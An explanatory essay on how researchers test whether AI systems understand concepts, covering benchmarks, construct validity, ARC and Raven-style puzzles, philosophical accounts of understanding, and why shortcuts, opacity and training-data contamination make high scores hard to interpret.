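# Testing whether an AI system understands concepts as people do

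## What is being tested, and the puzzles used to test it

A concept is a general idea, such as "same", "inside" or "barrier", that applies to many different cases. Someone who grasps a concept sees what its cases have in common, even when they look nothing alike. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) give the example of barriers, which include chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs. Only the fence is a physical object, but they all share a relation to someone or something trying to get somewhere, which they stop or make harder. A person who has grasped this relation can apply it to new cases. Odouard and Mitchell suggest that knowing about physical barriers helps a beginner understand how chess pieces move and why the knight, which can jump over other pieces, is different. They suggest it also helps a listener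 understand a jet-lagged traveller who talks of hitting a wall.

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether a machine can grasp a concept in this way, which is harder to establish for a machine than for a person. If a child calls a fence a barrier and can say why, adults generally assume that the child will recognize a locked gate as a barrier too. Odouard and Mitchell warn against making the same assumption about machines. A program that picks out photographs of fences may have a general idea of a barrier, or it may respond only to crossed wires. If every photograph of a barrier shows a chain-link fence, both kinds of program will give the same answers.

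### Language models and benchmarks

Much of the recent testing concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as AI models that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as translating or summarising. In the first stage of training, which requires the most computation, the model learns to predict how a text continues. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. Nobody enters a definition of "inside" or "barrier", so the model acquires whatever grasp it has of these concepts from examples. That grasp is stored in the weights, and people cannot simply read it off them.

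A reasoning model is a language model that developers have further trained to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then found a justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps take more computation for every question.

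Developers compare models using benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the number of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

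The standard procedure for such tests in machine learning is to divide the examples, often at random, into a training set and a test set. The system learns only from the training set, and researchers then score it on the held-out test set. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls this split the one simple trick that the whole field depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a well-known example, MNIST, which is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to identify the digit in each image, from zero to nine. Storing the training images would not be enough, because the test set contains different ones.

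The justification for the procedure is statistical. Let f be the model, let x₁ to xₙ be the test images and y₁ to yₙ the correct digits, and let ℓ be 1 when the model misreads an image and 0 when it reads it correctly. The model's empirical error is the average of ℓ over the test set:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model that misreads 30 images out of 1,000 has an empirical error of 0.03, or an accuracy of 97%. But researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average over the whole population of images from which the test set came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so developers cannot have trained on them. Each test example must be drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning a fixed population in which each kind of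 example has a set frequency, and the test set must be large enough.

These conditions also limit what a held-out test can establish. Suppose researchers randomly divide a collection that contains only pictures of physical barriers. A high score on the held-out pictures supports the prediction that the system will do well on more pictures of that kind, but it supports no prediction about tariffs, because the population didn't include them. With language models, even the separation of training and test data is uncertain. Hardt points out that because these models learn from huge collections of web text, evaluators neither know nor control what a model was trained on before the test.

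### Performance, competence and construct validity

Psychologists and linguists dealt with the gap between a score and an ability long before language models existed, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. A learner who stalls the car twice during a driving test has performed badly, whatever the reason.

Competence is the underlying ability, as distinct from performance on a test. Mitchell illustrates the difference in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not yet understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers believe that babies understand this much earlier, and suggest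 that the baby forgets the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to uncover it. If they are right, Piaget mistook a failure of performance for a lack of competence. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, make the same point about a child who fails a test on other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model may similarly fail because of the prompt's format. They add that success on a single test does not establish an ability either.

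Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A multiple-choice exam on road signs is a reasonable test of whether someone knows the signs but a poor test of whether they can drive. The term comes from the social sciences, where a construct is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs in this sense. Agreement between tests is one source of evidence for construct validity. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and this agreement should be distinguishable from a general tendency to do well on everything.

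Freiesleben and Zezulka write the underlying logic as M ∧ A → I. M is the measurement, I is the conclusion researchers want to draw, and A is the set of assumptions they need to get from M to I. For example, if M is a high score on puzzles about "inside" and "outside", and I is the claim that the system understands these two concepts, then A has to include something like the assumption that a system without the concepts would not have scored so well. Most of the disagreement about machine understanding concerns A, since the score itself is seldom in dispute.

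### Matrices, grids and letter strings

Many of the tests use puzzles made of simple shapes or letters. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, explain that such puzzles are attractive because the designer can state what prior knowledge a solver needs, which is impossible with everyday language and photographs because they draw on open-ended knowledge. The puzzles are mostly analogies, in which the solver has to do "the same thing" in a new situation. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people extend their concepts by analogy, for instance from bridging a river to bridging the gender gap. On that view, an analogy puzzle tests, on a small scale, whether the solver can take a concept from one case to another.

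John Raven created his Progressive Matrices in the 1930s as a nonverbal intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing and chooses the missing figure from eight candidates, so a random guess has a one in eight chance of being right. In a typical easy problem, each row shows polygons whose number of sides increases from left to right while their size and shade stay the same. The standard test has 60 problems, far too few to train a neural network, so researchers generate similar problems by computer. The RAVEN dataset, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, contains 70,000 of them, split into 42,000 for training, 14,000 for checking progress during development and 14,000 for the final test. The program that generates them selects a layout, such as one shape inside another, then the shapes, with their sizes, colours and angles, and a rule for the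 rows, such as constancy or progression. In the original version, it produced each of the seven wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the correct answer.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 tasks that he designed by hand, 200 of which he kept secret. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell, with no candidate answers to choose from.

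Here is a very simple task of this kind, a simplified variant of one in which Odouard and Mitchell have the solver extract the topmost object. All the grids are four cells wide and four cells high, on a black background. The first demonstration has a red stripe in the second row and a green stripe in the fourth, and only the red stripe remains in the output. The second has a yellow stripe at the top, with a blue and a red stripe further down, and only the yellow stripe remains. The first demonstration alone fits the rules "keep red" and "keep the second row", but the second excludes both. "Keep the topmost stripe and erase the rest" fits both demonstrations. The test grid has a green stripe in the third row and a cyan stripe in the fourth, so the answer is a black grid with a green stripe in the third row. A random guess would almost certainly be wrong, since there are 10¹⁶ ways to fill sixteen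 cells with ten colours.

People see such a task as coloured pictures. A language model usually receives it as text, with an integer in place of each colour. Mitchell gives the standard code: 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 5 grey, 6 magenta, 7 orange, 8 cyan and 9 brown. The task then looks like this:

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      4 4 4 4    4 4 4 4      0 0 0 0
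2 2 2 2 →  2 2 2 2      0 0 0 0 →  0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 →  ?
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      1 1 1 1    0 0 0 0      3 3 3 3
3 3 3 3    0 0 0 0      2 2 2 2    0 0 0 0      8 8 8 8
```

The integers are meant as arbitrary labels for the colours, so it means nothing that yellow's number, 4, is twice red's number, 2. But the text version contains numerical patterns that the pictures lack, and a solver can build a rule on them. In this task, it could find the first number other than 0, keep that number wherever it occurs, and replace everything else with 0. This rule produces the correct grid every time without using the concept of a stripe or a top.

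ARC tasks need no language and no facts about history or geography, but they do need some prior knowledge. The solver of the stripe task has to see four adjacent red cells as one thing, and has to know which way is up. Chollet drew on the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her collaborators developed to describe the basic ideas on which all later human learning builds. Moskvichev and colleagues name the parts that he took for granted:

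- **Objects:** the world divides into things that persist over time, move along continuous paths and affect one another on contact.
- **Number:** small quantities, and comparisons such as "largest" or "less than".
- **Basic geometry and topology:** lines, simple shapes, symmetry and containment.

Spelke's list also includes agents who act to achieve goals. Chollet mentions this idea too, but says his tasks may not strictly require it. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), children typically acquire core knowledge before age four. Mitchell notes that whether any of it is innate remains controversial. The test requires only that practically all human solvers have it.

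Letter-string analogies are older than ARC and use only letters. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, devised them as a miniature world for studying how people make analogies. If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt, replacing the last letter with its successor in the alphabet. Other problems require the solver to adapt the rule. For ppqqrrss, it is natural to treat each pair of letters as a unit and answer ppqqrrtt. For xyz, the rule fails because z has no successor. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb and colleagues (2022) built a set of such problems to compare a language model with university students. Some of the problems require transferring the rule from letters to real-world concepts. As in ARC, the solver must produce the answer rather than pick it from a list.

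Letter strings also show that the "correct" answer to an analogy is partly a matter of judgement. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013) discusses what should happen to ijk if abc changes to abd. Most people would say ijl, but the change could also be described as "replace the last letter with d", which gives ijd, or "replace the whole string with abd", which gives abd. Each answer follows from a rule that fits the example, and the rules differ only in how abstract they are. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, observe that Webb and colleagues relied on their own intuitions to decide which answers displayed abstract reasoning, and they adopt the same standard. Moskvichev and colleagues likewise write that they followed Chollet in constructing their ARC-style tasks from their own intuitions about which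 concepts are basic for people.

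## What counts as understanding a concept

Anyone who builds such puzzles needs some idea of what it takes to understand the concepts in them. Odouard and Mitchell propose that understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To test whether a system understands a concept, researchers must first state what understanding it requires.
2. A concept is a competence for generating endless conceptualizations of a category.
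3. Understanding a concept therefore requires using it in varied contexts.
4. A test of understanding should therefore start from a concept and present many different instances of it.

They never state the opening premise, but they assume it when they derive the design of their tests from a claim about what concepts are.

### Varied use as a working criterion

The definition of a concept used here comes from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (Barsalou, 2020) describes a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". A conceptualization is the idea of the category that a person forms on one occasion. Someone with the concept of pizza can think of a frozen pizza in a supermarket, a burnt one, or a cold slice for breakfast, without having stored any of these ideas beforehand. Many theories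 instead treat a concept as a fixed abstraction, such as a definition or a typical example.

Barsalou also has a theory of how people acquire this competence. When someone eats a pizza, the brain areas that process its look, smell, taste and texture become active, and other areas link their activity together. Over many meals the links grow into a network he calls a simulator, which the person can use to represent pizza when none is present. Odouard and Mitchell adopt only the definition, which applies to any system that can produce answers. A system that had learned only from text would have no such sensory network, so the full theory would be a reason to doubt its understanding before anyone had tested it.

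In concept-based evaluation, researchers choose the concepts that a system should know, then write a set of questions for each one that use it in many different forms. For "same", one problem might keep the colour of the shapes constant along a row, while another keeps their number constant or puts a small square inside a large one. These variants break the statistical conditions for a held-out test because the designer deliberately makes them differ from the training examples, and because they all come from one concept and so are not independent. An accuracy of 60% on the variants therefore depends on which ones the designer thought of, and does not estimate accuracy on a wider population of problems.

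On this argument, a system must be able to use a concept in varied contexts to count as understanding it. A system that can't do so lacks understanding, although a tester would first have to rule out a failure of performance, such as trouble with the format of the grids. A system that can do so might still lack understanding, because nothing in the argument excludes some other way of getting the answers right. No test can fully establish the ability either, since it covers endless contexts and a test can include only some of them. It is also unclear how varied the contexts must be, since a child who has never heard of import tariffs can surely know what a barrier is. Varied use is therefore a working behavioural criterion that researchers can check without looking inside the system, rather than a full definition of understanding.

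### Causal mental models

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether behaviour could ever be enough for understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish ability-based accounts, which define understanding by what a system can do, from model-based accounts, which define it by what the system has inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP looks up the time in a table of past observations and returns the recorded distance. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air friction, so on one test LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%. If understanding is just a matter of test scores, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION may understand them better because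 it represents how distance depends on time.

Varied questions would reveal the difference between these two programs, since LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table. But a longer table could include the missing times. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that a system built on look-up tables might mimic intelligence and still lack understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but they hold that it rests on concepts, by which they mean internal mental models of categories, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of what causes what. A face-recognition program can label faces, but it has no such model of them. It doesn't represent that faces belong to bodies, or what it means to face an unpleasant situation. Good models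 are also compact. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of understanding to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's epicycles, through Kepler's ellipses, to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity.

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, such models let people predict, generalize, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, test hypotheses by intervening in the world, and explain what they know. A tester can look for each of these abilities. Chen and colleagues describe the view of the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, EQUATION predicts that an object dropped on Earth, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. With the Moon's g of about 1.6, the same equation predicts 3.2 metres. A table of observations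 from Earth would not include the distance for the Moon. For "barrier", a tester could ask who would get into a university if it abolished its entrance exam, and who still would not.

In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer judged that even the best language models lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them. That judgement now looks dated. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and several studies in which language models solved tasks that researchers had thought required humanlike cognition. But these results demonstrate abilities, while Mitchell and Krakauer's account concerns the mental models behind them. They warn that a large enough system might reach near-perfect scores through statistical correlations alone. On their account, a test of abilities is therefore only indirect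 evidence of understanding. This is one reason why Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, tie understanding to mechanisms inside the network.

### Grounding in the world

A different objection concerns what a system's words are about. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass the person messages in Chinese, and the person follows the book to find suitable replies. The person seems to them to understand Chinese, but Searle claims that the person does not.

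In a related argument about how language models learn, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, which is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. They argue that a learner trained only on expressions has nothing from which to work out the pairing, however much data there is.

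They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send the kind of compliment that followed similar messages in the past, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

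On this account, tests should check whether a system connects words to things. Bender and Koller suggest training a model on Java code without any examples of what the programs do, then asking it to run one. They also suggest showing a photograph to a system that has never seen pictures paired with text, and asking how many of the dogs are jumping. They agree that both tests are unfair given the training, which they say is the point. An ARC-style test of "inside" would satisfy them less, because a system could complete every grid without connecting the word "inside" to boxes or rooms.

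The argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only systems that learn solely to predict strings of symbols. Bender and Koller exempt training data that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and they accept that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, give a learner partial access to what code means. Few of today's leading models fit the description. As Keller and Eisenmann note, many of them process images, audio or video as well as text, and developers often train them further on human ratings of their answers. The octopus thought experiment cannot settle how much grounding this provides to a particular system.

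Social externalism, a view that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, offers another reply. On this view, what a person's words refer to depends partly on the community that uses them. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by the word "elm", because other speakers can tell the two apart. A medical chatbot that has never had a headache might likewise share the concept of a headache with its users, even though it associates much less information with it than they do. On one version of the argument, the system must do more than use the word. It must have a job that concerns headaches, such as diagnosis, and not only words. It must also be able to recombine its concepts. If it can represent that some skin is red and a plant is green, it must be able to represent that the skin is green.

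A tester who accepted this view would check for recombination and ask what the system is for. Breadth of use would matter less, because a novice who applies "barrier" only to fences could have the concept but know little about it. Odouard and Mitchell's criterion measures how much a system can do with a concept, which may vary widely between two users who both have it.

### Sorting without words

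Psychologists have long tested concepts by asking people to group things that belong together. *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts* (Langland-Hassan and Davis, 2022) describes nonverbal sorting tasks as standard tests of conceptual understanding. In one item of the Cactus to Camels test, a passenger train appears above a motorcycle, a tractor, a lorry and a bus. The correct match is the bus, because both carry the public. The wrong options help determine which concept the item tests. If they had been a chair, a cat and a spoon, the more general concept "vehicle" would have been enough to pick the bus.

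The other pictures in a matching item affect how hard it is. Matching a German shepherd with a poodle is easy when the other pictures show kitchen utensils, but matching it with a chihuahua is hard when one of them shows a hyena, which looks more like a German shepherd than the chihuahua does. Langland-Hassan and Davis examined the answers of 146 people to 80 picture-matching trials and found almost no correlation (r = 0.088) between accuracy and how concrete the linking concept was. Ninety-three per cent matched a pair of scales with a gavel, which requires the concept of justice, while only 83% matched a Rubik's cube with a die. Visual similarity predicted accuracy better. They scored each trial by subtracting the rated similarity of the most similar wrong pair from that of the correct pair, so a trial with ratings of 4 and 6 out of 7 would score 2. People were more accurate on trials with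 higher scores.

This finding complicates the idea of varied use, because a question's difficulty depends on its wrong answers as well as on the instance it uses. A designer may choose tariffs as a hard instance of "barrier", but the question can still be easy if the wrong answers are absurd, while well-chosen wrong answers can make a question about fences hard. In ARC tasks, the alternatives are rules. The stripe task would be a much poorer test of "topmost" without its second demonstration, which excludes the rule "keep red". Sorting is also limited as a criterion, since a person can match two pictures correctly without being able to explain the concept or produce a new instance of it.

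### Using a concept and learning a new one

By 2026, much of the debate was about what can be concluded about a system from its internal representations. Keller and Eisenmann think critics misunderstand optimization and cognitive capacity when they infer from language models' simple training objective that the models' behaviour is mostly memorized patterns. They want a discussion that acknowledges the differences between people and models without ruling out machine cognition in advance.

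Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that a system may have a meaningful representation and use it well, and asks what else follows. She imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places. Each can say whether any two places connect and find the shortest route between them, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports that state whether a passage joins each of the fifteen possible pairs of places in a different network. One builds a new map, and the other keeps its old one. No question about the original map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference, because both systems would have given the same answer.

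Wu makes the same point about categories. Suppose a device belongs to a category if it has a trigger and a charge. Two systems may both classify every device correctly under this rule, while only one can work out a new rule from labelled examples. An intermediate system might adopt any new rule that someone states in full but be unable to work one out from examples. Wu argues that evidence for one of these abilities does not automatically count as evidence for another. She does not argue that language models lack any of them.

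A system that can use a familiar concept in varied ways may still be unable to acquire an unfamiliar one. ARC tasks come closer to testing acquisition, because the solver has to find a rule from examples. But Wu cautions that if a language model proposes many candidate programs and separate software checks them against the examples, success shows that the two together can find rules, not that the model could do so alone.

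### Whether a definition has to come first

Defining understanding before testing for it can be criticized as circular. If researchers define understanding a concept as using it in varied ways, and then test for varied use, the results will show how well a system meets the definition but not whether the definition is right. To check the definition, the researchers would need clear cases of systems that do and do not understand, and they would already need a way to recognize understanding to pick out those cases.

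Bender and Koller claim that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. Translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences, would seem to contradict this claim if they became as accurate as programs that learn from paired translations. Bender and Koller reply that such a result would mean, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. The reply is consistent, but it protects their definition of understanding from evidence, because success on a task that once looked like a test of understanding would only show that the task does not test it.

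The history of thermometers suggests a way out. To check whether mercury expands evenly as temperature rises, an investigator would need to know the true temperature, which only a trustworthy thermometer could supply. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists escaped this circle step by step, as definition and measurement improved each other. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then came to trust the instruments where the two conflicted. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type and rejected types that gave inconsistent readings. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute definition of temperature only in 1848, long after thermometers had become ordinary scientific instruments.

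In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl similarly argued that a psychological construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network may be vague at first. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, and researchers can revise any of them.

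If a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, researchers have a reason to add consistency between uses to their criterion for understanding, as the keystone framework does. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that the successes and failures of current models are unlike those of any natural intelligence, and may reveal parts of what people mean by "concept" that earlier research largely overlooked. Fixing the definition too early also carries a risk. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that psychologists use "concept" for three distinct kinds of knowledge, which people typically use in distinct mental processes, and that science should drop the word. *Machery's alternative to concepts and the problem of content* (Pino and Aguilera, 2018) disputes his proposal. But if he is right, a single definition at the outset would have combined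 kinds of knowledge that only further research could separate.

There is still a good argument for defining understanding first. Two scientists could agree on every score that LOOK-UP and EQUATION received and still disagree about which program understands falling objects. More scores of the same kind would not help them, because they disagree about what the scores are evidence of. Chen and colleagues conclude that resolving such a dispute requires an account of what understanding is, not just of what indicates it.

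The comparison with temperature also has a weakness. Thermometry could start from sensations on which people largely agreed, but people disagree about whether machines understand. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers were split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could and 49% disagreeing. People also tend to credit machines with understanding at the slightest hint of humanlike language, which is called the Eliza effect after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Untrained impressions are therefore a poor starting point for measuring machine understanding.

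A weaker version of the premise is still defensible after these arguments. Researchers need to state what they will count as evidence of understanding before they interpret a score, but the statement can be provisional and partial. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework that allows this, since researchers can vary the questions, answers and explanations they require. Odouard and Mitchell's argument needs only this weaker premise. They can treat varied use as a first criterion and revise it if a system meets it in a way that nobody would call understanding.

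### Three questions that often run together

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a system understands a concept, whether it understands it as people do, and how widely its ability generalizes. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Mitchell and Krakauer mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Both have superhuman predictive ability in their domains, and both seem to work by a kind of intuition alien to people. If they understand chess and proteins, they do so in a nonhuman way, and neither can perform the other's task. A beginner at chess may understand what it means for one piece to block another as other people do, and still fail to see it in most positions.

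In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) claims that current models understand, but denies that this means they have minds like ours. He also notes that people who say AI cannot "really think" often infer that it will never discover anything new, or will do badly on cases it has not seen before. These are predictions about generalization, so they need support from tests on new cases, separate from any judgment about understanding.

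Odouard and Mitchell treat two of the questions as one when they describe the goal as building systems that understand concepts "in a humanlike way". Their criterion measures breadth, and a system could meet it using a method that no person would use. To learn whether a system uses a concept as people do, researchers also have to examine the rules it states, its mistakes and how it relates concepts to one another. They also have to check that the comparison does not simply penalize unfamiliar methods.

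Breadth is the easiest of the three to investigate if researchers specify what they are testing. Chen and colleagues recommend putting every claim in the form "S understands T" and saying exactly what S and T are. S might be a language model alone, a model with access to the internet, or a model together with a person who guides it step by step. T might be "inside" in pictures of nested shapes, or "inside" in everything from boxes to inside jokes. If a model without tools solves nine out of ten problems about nested shapes given as text, that result holds whichever account of understanding is correct, but it supports no conclusion about whether the model understands inside jokes.

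## Why right answers from an opaque system are hard to interpret

Evaluators often cannot tell whether a system without the concept would have scored just as well. Test designers unknowingly leave patterns in their questions that can point to the right answers, and AI systems are too opaque for anyone to simply look inside and check whether they used those patterns.

### How shortcuts arise

A shortcut is a pattern in a test that yields right answers without the concept the designer wanted to measure. The RAVEN matrices contained one, because the program that generated them made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the correct answer. If the correct answer is a medium-sized grey pentagon, the eight candidates might be these:

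| Candidate | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | medium | grey |
| 2 | pentagon | small | grey |
| 3 | pentagon | medium | black |
| 4 | square | medium | grey |
| 5 | pentagon | medium | grey |
| 6 | pentagon | large | grey |
| 7 | hexagon | medium | grey |
| 8 | pentagon | medium | white |

A solver can answer correctly without noticing that the number of sides increases along each row of the matrix. It can ignore the matrix and choose the most common value of each attribute among the eight candidates. Five are pentagons, six are medium-sized and six are grey. Only candidate 5 has all three properties, and it is the correct answer. This method works because each wrong candidate differs from the correct answer in only one attribute, so the correct values are usually the most common.

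Odouard and Mitchell report that networks could reach over 90% accuracy when researchers trained them on the answer choices alone. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people who saw the complete problems averaged 84%. Other groups later released corrected versions, RAVEN-FAIR and I-RAVEN, whose wrong choices seem harder to exploit. Several systems have beaten 84% on those versions too, so the flaw does not explain every high score. The two networks that Odouard and Mitchell tested could not have used the flaw at all, because they score each choice separately, without comparing it with the others.

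Training encourages shortcuts because any pattern that predicts the answer reduces errors, whether or not the designer intended it. Odouard and Mitchell think shortcuts are more likely when the solver picks from a list of candidate answers, and warn that computer-generated problems can contain subtle biases.

In some early examples, image classifiers recognized pictures of animals by their blurry backgrounds, and others recognized cows by the surrounding landscape. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem if its photographs had the same kinds of background as the training photographs.

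Language tests can have the same weakness. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011 as a test of intelligent behaviour. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The solver must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People use what they know about trees and roofs, but a language model has probably read about many more repaired roofs than repaired trees, so it can answer by choosing the more common pairing.

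In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model could find right answers through associations between words. They altered a test's sentences so that they no longer made sense, then gave them to RoBERTa, a model that had scored more than 80% on the original test in some cases. RoBERTa still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, although guessing would yield no more than 50%. Some of its success on the original test must therefore have come from such associations.

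### Three kinds of opacity

Researchers might settle such doubts if they could see how a system reached its answer. Three obstacles prevent this, and each leaves open a different explanation for a right answer.

Nobody can read the reasons for a model's answers from its weights. An evaluator may have every number in the network and still not know whether the network represents a stripe or merely the first number other than 0. This makes it impossible to rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell agrees that human intelligence is in many ways a black box too. Psychologists infer its mechanisms from behaviour, but they already know a great deal about how people learn and where they tend to go wrong. Evaluators have much less of this background knowledge about language models. Interpretability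 research aims to make the weights more informative.

Undisclosed training data is a separate problem. A company can publish a model's weights without saying what it trained the model on, and evaluators then cannot rule out that the training data included the test questions. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher whom Ananya interviewed, says only the company could resolve this uncertainty, by releasing the data. Even then, evaluators might have to search millions of items for a match.

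The third obstacle is hidden reasoning. If a company withholds a model's chain of thought or provides only a summary, evaluators see a correct answer but not the attempts before it. They cannot rule out that the model tried many rules and kept one that happened to fit. Discussing a model that solved an open mathematical problem, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she did not know how much text it had generated, how many wrong paths it had taken, or how it had recognized the right one.

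The cost of running a system can indicate how much hidden processing it does, but not what that processing is. A pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.5% on a set of 100 ARC tasks that Chollet had kept from the public. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that the computation cost an estimated $5,000 per task, which implies a great deal of processing for each small puzzle. Evaluators would learn more from a complete chain of thought, although they would still have to check that the written steps had anything to do with the answer.

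### Contamination and approximate retrieval

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It happens easily because researchers publish their benchmarks on the web. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that the training data for GPT-4, its 2023 model, included parts of two well-known benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP.

ARC has a similar problem. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 training set. Beger and colleagues think other leading models have probably had similar exposure. This was allowed, since Chollet published those 400 tasks to give solvers a general idea of the concepts involved, and it doesn't mean the models had seen the tasks he kept secret. But a high score on the 400 public tasks is no longer evidence that a model can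 solve unfamiliar puzzles, and Beger and colleagues advise caution about their own results on those tasks.

To avoid contamination, Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks by hand. These can't be exact copies of tasks in a model's training data, but they make scores harder to compare. Beger and colleagues estimate that the new tasks are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so a model may do worse on them for reasons other than contamination. They have also put the tasks online, where future models may train on them.

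Even a new question may closely resemble questions in a language model's training data. The model may then work out an answer from those similar questions and their answers, without the general ability that the test is supposed to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. Mitchell compares it to a student who has memorized a textbook problem and its solution without learning the principle, and who cannot solve a slightly different version.

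Nouha Dziri and colleagues took GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, and trained it further on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on problems from that training but did poorly on others. They also found that the intermediate steps in models' answers could be completely wrong even when the final product was right. A score based only on final answers would have counted those answers as successes.

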